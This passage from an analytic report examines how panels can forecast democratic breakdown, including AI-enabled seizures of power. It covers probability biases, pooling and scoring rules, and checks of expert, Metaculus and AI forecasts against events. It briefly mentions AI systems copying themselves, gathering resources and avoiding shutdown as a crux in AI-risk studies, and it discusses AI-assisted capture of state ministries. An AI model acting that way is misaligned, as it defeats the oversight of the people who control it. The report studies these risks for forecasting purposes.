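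*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, explains such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Replacing a broad description with a list of cases, which the theory calls unpacking, raises the judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it. Participants might have treated the list as a hint from the researchers, so Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to read their own number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

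A panel's answer form can have the same effect. Suppose the form divides sudden shock into a military coup, a self-coup, open-ended emergency rule and a seizure with foreign help, but has only one line for gradual degradation. If the panel would have given sudden shock a total of 4%, and splitting it inflates that total as much as in the experiment on deaths (73 ÷ 58, or about 1.26 times), the four lines will add up to about 5%. The organisers can avoid this by dividing every trajectory into about the same number of parts, or by asking for the totals first. They can also ask how many of 1,000 similar democracies would follow each trajectory, because Tversky and Koehler found the inflation weaker for frequencies than for probabilities.

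An analyst can't simply divide the inflation out afterwards, because its size and even its direction vary. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's judgements of the parts sometimes added up to more than their judgement of the whole, and sometimes to less.

### What scenario exercises did to experts

Scenario planning both adds causes and splits outcomes. Philip Tetlock tested the effects in his long study of political forecasts, published as a book in 2005. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, in which experts estimated whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. When they then estimated many detailed branches, which combined election results, referendum results,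 economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

Tetlock's "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, did worst, with a total of 2.09. They had otherwise forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea. Their willingness to imagine other possibilities usually helped them, but here it led them to find too many branches plausible.

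Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% doesn't necessarily correct them. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that imagining a scenario inflated its probability more if the scenario involved change than if it preserved the status quo. Suppose a fox initially gives 30% to change and 70% to no change (an invented split). After the exercise, the branches with change add up to 119% and those without it to 90%, for a total of 209%. Rescaling gives change 119 ÷ 209, or 57%, nearly twice the original estimate. According to Collins, rescaling left the foxes in Tetlock's study only about as accurate as the hedgehogs, though LeCompte calls the evidence for a loss of accuracy limited.

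Later evidence on scenarios was more favourable. Tetlock helped to run the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says that the project gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught people to examine their assumptions, consider best and worst cases and make their probabilities add up to 100%. Collins considers the training a rare success among attempts to teach people to overcome their biases. Planners can therefore keep using scenarios, as long as they don't judge how likely a scenario is by how vivid it is.

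### Do vivid dangers crowd out slow ones?

Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, studied how often people think various causes of death occur. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some causes compared with others that were equally common, which the researchers attributed partly to how much people heard about each cause and how memorable it was. The researchers expected people to overestimate dramatic deaths such as homicides and underestimate "quiet killers". A coup in a rich democracy is both rare and dramatic, so both biases would push estimates of its likelihood up. Gradual degradation is more like the quiet killers, so people may underestimate it.

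Tetlock's results give little support to the opposite worry, that people extend slow trends too readily, for instance by assuming that a country that has lost 0.03 a year on a democracy index will keep losing it. According to LeCompte, Tetlock's forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did so more than well-informed generalists. Collins adds that simple rules projecting the recent past forward beat the experts. If the experts' main fault had been extending trends, those rules would have had the same fault.

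For a democracy already in decline, though, "the recent past" could mean its current level or its current rate of decline, which give different forecasts. Since most recent declines were later reversed, a forecaster shouldn't project that rate a decade ahead without a reason. Better evidence on slow political change takes a long time to collect, and Tetlock and colleagues needed 25 years to collect theirs.

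The experiments on causes of death suggest that panels may overrate sudden shocks, but none of this research compared slow with sudden democratic decline. A panel could test for this bias by giving a random half of its members a vivid account of a coup before they answer. If that half gave sudden shock a much higher probability than the other half did, the organisers would know that the story had influenced the estimate.

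### Two opposite traps

The probability of a chain of steps falls quickly as steps are added, as the Silicon blackmail scenario showed. If each of five steps towards capture has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole route has only a 17% chance.

Unlikely routes to democratic breakdown add up, just as small yearly risks do. A forecaster who examines ten independent routes one at a time, each with a 1% chance, may dismiss them all, but the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%.

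Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by telling themselves stories will favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A well-planned coup resembles the first kind of outcome. Degradation can begin in many ways, such as with an unfilled judgeship, a bankrupt newspaper or a ministry that no longer understands its software, so its probability is easier to underestimate.

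Each calculation can also mislead in the other direction. The 70% has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, and people often forget to raise it accordingly. If a party that rewrites the election law is also likely to pack the courts, the later steps might each have a 90% chance once the first has happened, and the chance of all five steps is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or 46%. A sceptic can also make almost any danger look negligible by dividing it into more steps and refusing to put any of them above 70%.

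The combined estimate for the ten routes depends just as much on its assumptions. If each route has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6%. If they all require the army to stand aside, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower, though it can't be below the 1% chance of any single route. The 1% itself may only be the smallest number that a panel member feels comfortable writing down. If the true figure is 0.2% for each, the chance of at least one of ten independent routes is about 2%.

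### How to ask a panel

The order of the steps matters, because a forecaster who has heard a confident colleague can't easily recover her own opinion.

1. **Fix the questions.** The organisers write the resolution criteria and deadlines, list every outcome and divide each trajectory into about as many parts. They also choose the pooling rule now, so that nobody can later pick the one that gives a welcome answer.
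2. **Collect private estimates.** Each member gives a yearly rate and a probability for the whole period before reading any scenario or seeing anyone else's numbers. Someone who writes 1% a year and 30% for ten years has contradicted herself, unless she expects the rate to rise, and can correct the mistake in private.
3. **Ask for reasons.** Members name the base rate they started from and explain why they moved away from it. They also say what the probability would be if their general view of politics or AI were wrong, which, according to Collins, few of Tetlock's experts considered unprompted. A member who is 80% sure of a view that implies a 1% risk, but would put the risk at 20% if that view were wrong, should answer 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.
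4. **Discuss the reasons.** The organisers circulate them without names. Someone with a low estimate then summarises the case for a high one until the people who hold it accept the summary, and the other side does the same. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that the best teams in the tournaments could disagree without being disagreeable and valued this kind of summary. The aim is to share information, and members don't have to agree on a number.
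5. **Let members revise in private.** Most will probably move too little. When events proved Tetlock's experts wrong, foxes changed their opinions by 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required and hedgehogs by only 19%. If evidence should raise an estimate from 10% to 25%, a typical fox would stop at about 19% and a typical hedgehog at about 13%.
6. **Pool the revised estimates.** The organisers publish the individual numbers next to the pooled one, so that readers can see how far the members disagree.

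If the panel meets every year, its members should also lower their estimates as the deadline approaches. At a steady 1% a year, the risk is 4.9% with five years left and 1% with one year left. Tetlock says forecasters in the tournaments sometimes lowered their estimates too quickly and lost points when the event happened at the last minute.

### Turning many forecasts into one

Averaging forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel out. Collins reports that in Tetlock's study, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes were in different directions.

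If three members of a panel put the ten-year risk of a sudden shock at 1%, 2% and 20%, the panel's forecast depends heavily on the rule used to combine their estimates.

| Rule | Result | Defensible when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.7% | One of the three views is probably right and nobody knows which |
| Median | 2% | Some answers may be careless or tactical |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | Each member has weighed different evidence with care |

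The mean treats the three members' answers as possible accounts of the world, each equally likely to be right. That makes sense if the member who said 20% may know something about the army that the others don't. But her answer makes up most of the total, so if she has misread the question, the forecast will be far too high.

Such a mistake doesn't affect the median, which would still be 2% if she had said 90%. This is also a weakness, because the median ignores the size of a warning that might be justified.

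To take the geometric mean, the organisers first convert each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three forecasts become 1/99, 1/49 and 1/4. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.0372, which convert back to a probability of 0.0372 ÷ 1.0372, or 3.6%.

Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds gives the same result whether members update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all three members learn something that is three times as likely if a shock is coming as if it isn't. They get 10.0% in either order. With the ordinary mean, they would get 17.2% if they updated first and 19.9% if they pooled first. The drawback of the geometric mean is that a single forecast near zero can pull the result down sharply. If the lowest member had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the result would fall from 3.6%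 to 0.8%, while the ordinary mean would hardly change. A panel that uses the geometric mean for rare events should ask anyone with an extremely low estimate to justify it.

When combining forecasts, the Good Judgment Project gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, then sometimes moved the result further from 50%, which is called extremizing. Tetlock gives the example of five advisers who each put the chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound at 70%. If they relied on different kinds of information, such as satellite pictures and human informants, their combined evidence is stronger than any one adviser's. The project's statisticians would have raised the estimate to roughly 85%. Tetlock calls this approach aggressive and says that it won the tournament but occasionally failed badly.

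Panels on democracy should be very wary of pushing a combined forecast away from 50%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 85% roughly squares its odds, and squaring the odds of a 2% forecast lowers it to about 0.04%. When experts agree about a rare event, their combined forecast should instead move away from the base rate. If two experts both start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds separate evidence that doubles it to 2%, together they have reason to go up to about 4%.

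### Two studies of people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion brings forecasters closer to agreement, and found that months of argument did little to narrow the gap between superforecasters and experts. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent the summer and early autumn of 2022 estimating dangers to humanity, first alone and then in teams, with rewards for good arguments. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts.

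In the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI, people who disagreed worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked on the question for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small shifts show that even patient discussion can change little. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

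The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups nearly agreed about the likelihood of a broader set of severe harms from AI within 1,000 years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

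A panel on democracy would probably split the same way, between members who expect AI to change politics completely and members who trust the historical record. If one half gave sudden shock 20% and the other 0.12%, the mean would be about 10% and the geometric mean of odds would give 1.7%, and neither number would match what anyone on the panel believed. The organisers should then report the two groups separately and say which assumptions divide them. They should also ask about several time periods, because people who seem to disagree about whether something will happen may mostly disagree about when.

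Such a panel would have some advantages over the two studies. Democracies have broken down before, so its members could at least debate a base rate. They could also check some of their short-term forecasts against elections and court rulings within a year or two, whereas nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

### AI systems as forecasters

In 2019, Tetlock said that algorithms had a very hard time with the geopolitical questions in forecasting tournaments. Language models have since changed that. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly asks AI systems and people questions whose answers nobody yet knows. On its measure of error, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 0.25, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the best AI system, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. AI systems had already overtaken the general public. The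 institute calculated that if they kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the present one.

AI can also help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues found that people with a capable AI assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than people with a weaker one. An assistant told to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped about as much as one told to forecast well. Perhaps people benefited from thinking through an answer with an assistant, whatever the quality of its advice.

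An AI forecaster's most useful feature for a panel on democracy may be that it can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. The organisers could ask it for the probability of a sudden shock as a whole, then split into four parts, then with a cyberattack added, and check whether its answers are consistent. If they aren't, the wording of the questions may well mislead the human members too.

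The panel shouldn't count a hundred runs of one model as a hundred independent forecasts. Averaging the runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors that come from the model's training. Different companies' models may also have been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement doesn't justify extremizing. Most test questions resolve within months, and a good score on those is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the next ten years. In capture scenarios, an AI company's model could be biased when estimating how likely AI companies are to gain control of a ministry, because its developer has an interest in the answer. The panel's organisers should at least put that question to models from several companies, including one they can run on their own computers.

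## How well such forecasts have matched events

Even a panel that words its questions carefully and pools its answers sensibly can be wrong, and the only direct check is to compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. Experts forecasting bad events in American politics expected about twice as many as occurred. The best evidence on political forecasts over decades is one small study of nuclear weapons and borders. There is no record to check for forecasts of a seizure of power with AI.

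### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 10% happen about one time in ten. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. It is possible to do one without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 100 countries suffer a sharp democratic decline in a year, and that three forecasters had made these predictions:

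| Forecaster | Probabilities | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every country | Perfect | None | 0.090 |
| B | 50% for 20 countries, including the ten that decline, and 0% for the rest | Perfect | Good | 0.050 |
| C | 90% for the same 20 countries and 0% for the rest | Poor | As good as B's | 0.082 |

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (f − x)² over all questions, where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

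C knew as much as B about which countries were in danger. Anyone who had seen her record could correct her next forecasts by reading 90% as 50%. A similar correction would not help A, who gave every country the same number.

### Scoring forecasts of rare shocks

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe. If the penalty were instead the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, someone who thought an event had a 5% chance would do best by saying 0%.

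The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, so again a lower score is better. The two rules treat small probabilities very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

If a coup happens, an adviser who gave it a 5% chance did much better than one who gave it 1%, because she assigned it five times the probability. The Brier score shows only a slight difference between them, since both receive close to the maximum penalty of 1. The logarithmic score has no maximum penalty. A forecaster who said 0.01% would receive a penalty of 9.2, and one who said 0% would receive an infinite penalty.

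The scoring rule affects what forecasters have reason to say. If the true chance of a coup is 5%, an adviser who says 1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 3%, from 0.0475 to 0.0491, but her expected log score by 21%. Even if she rules the coup out, her expected Brier score rises only to 0.05. An adviser who wants to sound reassuring could therefore dismiss every rare danger with little effect on her Brier score. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes.

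The drawback is that one event can outweigh years of good forecasts, so who has the best record could depend on how a dispute over whether an emergency decree met the resolution criteria is settled. Tetlock and colleagues also had to treat every 0% forecast in their own study as 1% to avoid infinite scores. A panel can publish both scores if it decides beforehand which one determines any prize.

### Why a hundred answers settle little

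Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 possible coups a 2% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. If the first is right, about two coups should happen, and if the second is right, about five, though the actual number could be higher or lower by chance. An observer who sides with the second forecaster whenever at least four coups happen, and with the first otherwise, will be wrong 14% of the time if the true chance is 2% and 26% of the time if it is 5%.

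If exactly three events happen, the evidence favours the 2% forecast by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. The forecasters' Brier scores would be nearly equal (0.0292 and 0.0295), as would their log scores (0.137 and 0.140), because there are too few events for any scoring rule to separate the forecasters clearly.

With 1,000 questions, the expected numbers would be 20 and 50, and the observer could usually tell them apart. But if she asked about 30 rich democracies once a year, she would need about 33 years to collect 1,000 answers. Those answers would provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones, because the countries' risks are linked.

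### Experts who expected too much bad news

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth College and other universities, has surveyed experts on American democracy since 2017. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts from four of these surveys, which asked about 82 events. Little classed 73 of the events as unambiguously bad for democracy, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths, and set aside neutral ones, such as Joe Biden's nomination in 2024. By the time of the study, it was clear whether 69 of the 73 had happened.

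On average, experts gave these events a 45% chance, and 22% of them happened. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44% and only 11% of the events occurred. Low forecasts were much closer to the truth than high ones:

| Individual expert's forecast | How often the events happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% (5% on average) | 3% |
| 40–50% | Less than 25% |
| Over 90% | 61% |

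Like forecaster C, the experts gave probabilities that were too high but were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50% chance, only one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Of the 16 events with a median above 75%, 13 happened.

Little therefore proposes correcting the forecasts by fitting a curve that shows how often events with a given forecast have happened, then replacing each new forecast with the value on the curve. Individual experts had an average Brier score of 0.20. Taking the median expert's forecast for each event lowered it to 0.17, and correcting the median lowered it to 0.10. Someone who knew in advance that 22% of the events would happen, and gave each of them a 22% chance, would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The uncorrected median of some 250 experts per event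 was therefore about as accurate as giving every event that same 22% chance.

The correction changes some forecasts a lot. In November 2024, the median expert gave a 70% chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend their removal, and a 50% chance that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, would be removed by June 2025. The corrected figures were 41% and 14%. The parliamentarian kept her post, so the corrected forecast has a Brier score of 0.02 and the original has one of 0.25.

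One such success is weak evidence, and the improvement to 0.10 is probably somewhat overstated, because the study measured it on the same events it had used to fit the curve. The experts made about 17,500 forecasts, but they covered only 69 events. Many of these events were connected because they depended on the behaviour of the same president or the outcome of the same election. The curve comes from American events, mostly with short deadlines, so it cannot reliably correct an estimate of the chance of a coup in 2035.

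The study also provides some evidence on Little and Meng's suggestion that pessimistic experts lower a country's democracy scores. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings also made the worst forecasts, only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which supports the suspicion that pessimism and low ratings go together. But specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic group, although they still overstated the danger by almost 20 percentage points. People who had answered ten or more surveys were also more accurate than newcomers. An index that relies on experienced country specialists should therefore suffer less from this bias. The study can't show whether experts have become more pessimistic over time, because the questions changed from survey to survey.

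### An index made of forecasts

In December 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus and Bright Line Watch launched the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), which routinely scores such forecasts. Its 39 questions cover subjects such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Each is about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period, such as the Justice Department charging a journalist under the Espionage Act. The index is the average probability across the questions, and the most accurate forecasters share $10,000 in prizes.

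By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events forecast for 2025–2026 had happened, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). That total excludes two questions. Metaculus annulled one about company mergers because its wording misdescribed the agencies' roles and required information that isn't public. It mistakenly answered yes to the other, about military deployments in cities, and had to withdraw and relaunch it.

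The five events that forecasters had thought most likely all happened, but so did two that they had put at 13% and 7%. The 13% event was a large government contract for a company that had given $1 million to a group linked to the president. The 7% event was a senior military officer's entry into an election campaign too soon after leaving active service. Both had already happened while the forecasts were still that low. Hardly anyone on the site had noticed, but AI forecasting systems detected them.

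Two of these systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, had given the events probabilities between 92% and 100%. They also gave high probabilities to several other events because they counted something in the news as already meeting the criteria, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. Preseen gave 98% to the repeal of a state law that protects critics from abusive lawsuits, while Metaculus forecasters gave it 3%. The scores of people and machines on such questions measure how thoroughly they search the news and how they read the rules, as well as how well they foresee events.

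Nobody can judge the calibration of the 2025–2026 forecasts before the period ends on 31 December 2026. A question can resolve as yes as soon as the event happens, but it normally resolves as no only at the deadline. All 11 answers in August were therefore yes, and a forecaster who had given every event a 100% chance would have looked perfect.

### The complaint that the questions lean one way

A commenter on the launch announcement objected that left-wing academics had listed things they thought the Trump administration might do and called them threats to democracy. The commenter said the list left out questions that would make the current administration look good or the previous one look bad. The index also records that the Justice Department under President Biden did not override its normal procedures to protect the president's family, although it had offered his son a plea deal that critics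 considered lenient.

Metaculus replied that it would reconsider describing Bright Line Watch as nonpartisan. It defended the group's record, noting that its experts had rated democracy less harshly than the public did during Trump's first term, that its reports had also criticised Biden, and that right-leaning media outlets cite its research. It added that the index tests the group's experts by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes and with other people's forecasts.

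The reply answers only part of the complaint, because choosing questions that lean one way does distort the level of the index. If 39 questions average 40%, adding 11 about abuses more typical of the other party, at 5% each, would lower the index to 32% without any change in the country. The scoring of each question is unaffected, since a forecaster who expects too much wrongdoing from one president will lose points regardless of who wrote the list.

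Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* similarly considers the index's values for 2021–2024 nearly useless for comparing presidents. The organisers calculated them after the fact from questions written in 2025, and people who list dangers tend to think of the latest ones. Astral Codex Ten has more confidence in the forecasts for 2027–2028, which implied an index that peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later settled at 39%. It also expects the list of questions, if left unchanged, to become fairer over time as the parties' habits change.

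### What the 2026 midterms settled

One question in the index asked whether at least two losing major-party candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections. In the summer, the experts' forecast was 14% after the correction for pessimism, and the Metaculus forecasters' was 17%. Three AI systems gave 26%, 37% and 42%.

Most losing candidates conceded, and The Week's *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (2026) reports that most Republicans accepted the results, including several candidates who had built their careers on doubting elections. The best-known holdout was Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska. Rivas (2026), in *Sen. Dan Sullivan campaign says it won’t concede Alaska Senate race*, reported on 16 November that his campaign said it would not concede before the state certified the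 result. He conceded after certification, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Loser Finally Concedes in Message Sent From 3900 Miles Away* (2026).

Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, quoting a New York Times report that failing to concede may be more common than ever. But the report also covered House races, which don't count for this question, and it appeared while some results were still open. The answer is therefore probably no, although it can't become official before the end of the year. If it is no, the experts will score 0.02, the Metaculus forecasters 0.03 and the middle AI system 0.14, where lower is better. If enough obscure refusals turn up to make it yes, the scores will be 0.74, 0.69 and 0.40, and the AI system will have done best.

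Forecasters also agreed that it was very unlikely anyone would block certification of an election over fraud or foreign interference. The Justice Department did sue to delay certification in Alaska, arguing that a second candidate named Dan Sullivan might have confused voters. The state certified the result anyway, and the department then told the court its case was moot.

Alaska shows why forecasters should separate attempts from successes. Bright Line Watch asked its experts about both. If a losing candidate refused to concede, they gave a 27% chance that the rightful winner would not be in office by the end of January 2027. Multiplied by the 14% chance of refusals, that gives about a 4% chance of both happening. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent in 2027 or 2028, they gave a 79% chance of charges and a 7% chance of a conviction by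 the end of 2030. Attempts happen often enough to give forecasters a record within a few years, but the successes, which are what end democracies, may be too rare to show whether the same people can predict them too.

### Scoring a slow decline

Forecasters can score predictions of gradual decline, which has no single date, if they agree on a measure, a threshold and a publication date. On 1 January 2026, Vox's *26 things we think will happen in 2026* (2026) gave a 60% chance that V-Dem would reclassify the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy. Zack Beauchamp, the journalist who made the forecast, weighed Trump's attacks on constitutional limits against the opposition's success in the 2025 elections and said he had low confidence in it. V-Dem made the change in its next report, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

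The same article gave the Democrats a 95% chance of winning at least one house of Congress, which they did, for a score of 0.0025. Two good scores are too few to show that Vox is well calibrated. The forecast about V-Dem was also easier than it looks, because the year V-Dem was assessing had already ended and only its experts' judgment of that year remained uncertain.

A single yes-or-no question also loses information, because it treats a fall to just below the line the same as a collapse. A forecaster could instead answer several questions about the same index. Suppose that before the report she had given an 80% chance to an American score below 0.70, 60% to one below 0.65, 35% to one below 0.60 and 15% to one below 0.55. The actual score was 0.57, so the first three happened and the fourth didn't. Her Brier scores would be 0.04, 0.16, 0.42 and 0.02, an average of 0.16. The third is the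 highest because she didn't expect so large a fall. The four answers still amount to one test, because they all depend on the same number.

Bright Line Watch's ratings allow more frequent tests. Its experts rate American democracy from 0 to 100 several times a year, and Metaculus asks forecasters to predict the rating at the end of each year. The rating was 54 in September 2025. Metaculus forecasters predicted a year-end rating of 50, and Mantic, an AI system, predicted 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that experts who answered in late December and the first days of January gave an average rating of 60, while those who answered after American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January gave 56.

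Both forecasts were too low whichever figure one uses, and repeating September's 54 would have been closer. The forecasters may have expected a decline to continue when it had already levelled off. The July 2026 rating was 60, and that summer Metaculus forecasters predicted another fall, to 51 by the end of the year, while two AI systems predicted a fall to 56.

These ratings can also be used to partly check longer-range forecasts. In July 2026, experts expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. Only one of the three forecasts can be tested, and the result will depend on what experts think in 2032. The 23-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts reflects present fears and isn't supported by any track record.

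### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Most old forecasts of distant events can't be used to measure how accurate long-range forecasting is. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that they were often too vague to judge and rarely came with probabilities. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. There was also usually no simpler method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell a good forecaster from one who had picked easy questions.

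Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
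|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 13 in 1988, 34 in 1997 | 34 in 1997 |
| Specialists among them | 4 in 1988, 11 in 1997 | 9 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 in 42 questions | 9 in 40 questions |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than the generalists, mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries where proliferation would happen from those where it would not. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Over 10 and 25 years they also beat a rule that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and everyone's errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they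 did on nuclear weapons.

The samples are tiny. The five changes in nuclear status involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the last two appeared in both years' questions. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they could not express a risk of 2%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. A study with a scale this coarse can't show whether anyone can estimate the chance of a very rare shock.

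Forecasters also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who gives an event a 10% chance over five years should give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more gave lower figures for the longer periods than their first answers implied. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have expected the risk to fall. That expectation would be reasonable, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that it fits the period from 1997 to 2022. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct pattern. For a panel on democracy, this is a reason to distrust a 25-year estimate barely higher than its five-year one, unless the members explain why they expect the danger to pass.

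Sceptics of long-range forecasting can point out that the researchers deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, and that the period was fairly calm. In their view, the nuclear specialists were lucky or only had to rule out countries that anyone who followed the news could have ruled out. They can add that specialists failed to beat generalists on borders, a subject closer to ordinary politics.

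Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well, and they call their result a proof of concept. To answer the objection that the specialists were lucky, they rescored the forecasts, once counting only the hard cases and once as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon. The specialists kept their lead both times. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas no comparable principles explain why borders move. They don't claim to have settled the debate, and they want both sides to state in advance which results would change their minds, because each side can currently explain away almost any result.

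The decline of a democracy seems harder to forecast than the spread of nuclear weapons. It depends on what leaders attempt, how judges respond and whether voters care, and it has no material bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a bomb. The sceptics' reading is therefore the safer guide to 25-year forecasts of gradual degradation or capture. An AI-enabled seizure of power may be a partial exception, because it would need capable systems and perhaps automated weapons. Specialists could track the spread of these, even if nobody can predict who would misuse them.

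### What can be tested before a first case

Forecasters can build a usable record on events that happen often worldwide. Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts averages seven or eight a year between 1950 and 2010. If about 4% of countries drop a V-Dem category every two years, a panel that forecasts all 179 will see about seven drops in each period and 35 in a decade. That is enough to reveal an error as large as that of Bright Line Watch's experts, but not one as small as the gap between 2% and 3%. Court defiance, prosecutions of opponents and refusals to concede are also frequent enough in some countries for forecasts of them to be scored.

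Forecasts of a first AI-enabled seizure of power can't be calibrated in this way, and waiting to see whether one happens won't help much. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk in a rich democracy is 0.3% or 0.03%. If 30 such countries go ten years without a seizure, and their risks are independent, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to 31%.

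A good record on other questions is an imperfect substitute. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored 3.2 on the logarithmic rule, where lower is better, and the generalists 2.6. People who are usually right about ordinary dangers tend to give low probabilities to extraordinary ones, so they score best until one happens.

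The organisers can still run partial tests. They can check that a panel's figures are consistent with one another, and they can score forecasts of the conditions a seizure of power would need. For instance, they can ask whether any democracy's army will have more than 1,000 armed drones that can fire without a person's approval by the end of 2028, or whether one company will supply the AI systems of both the interior and the defence ministry.

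These forecasts are worth scoring because errors multiply along a chain of conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four conditions a 30% chance, assuming that the ones before it are met. All four then have a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of being met. If her record on similar questions shows that events she puts at 30% happen only 15% of the time, and the same correction applies to every step, the probability falls to 0.15⁴, or 0.05%. Each step was too high by a factor of two, so the final estimate was too high by a factor of sixteen. Underestimates multiply in the same way, so a panel that had underestimated how fast armies automate should raise its estimate of a seizure of power, even if no one has yet attempted one.

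## Ranking the trajectories when harm and reversibility differ

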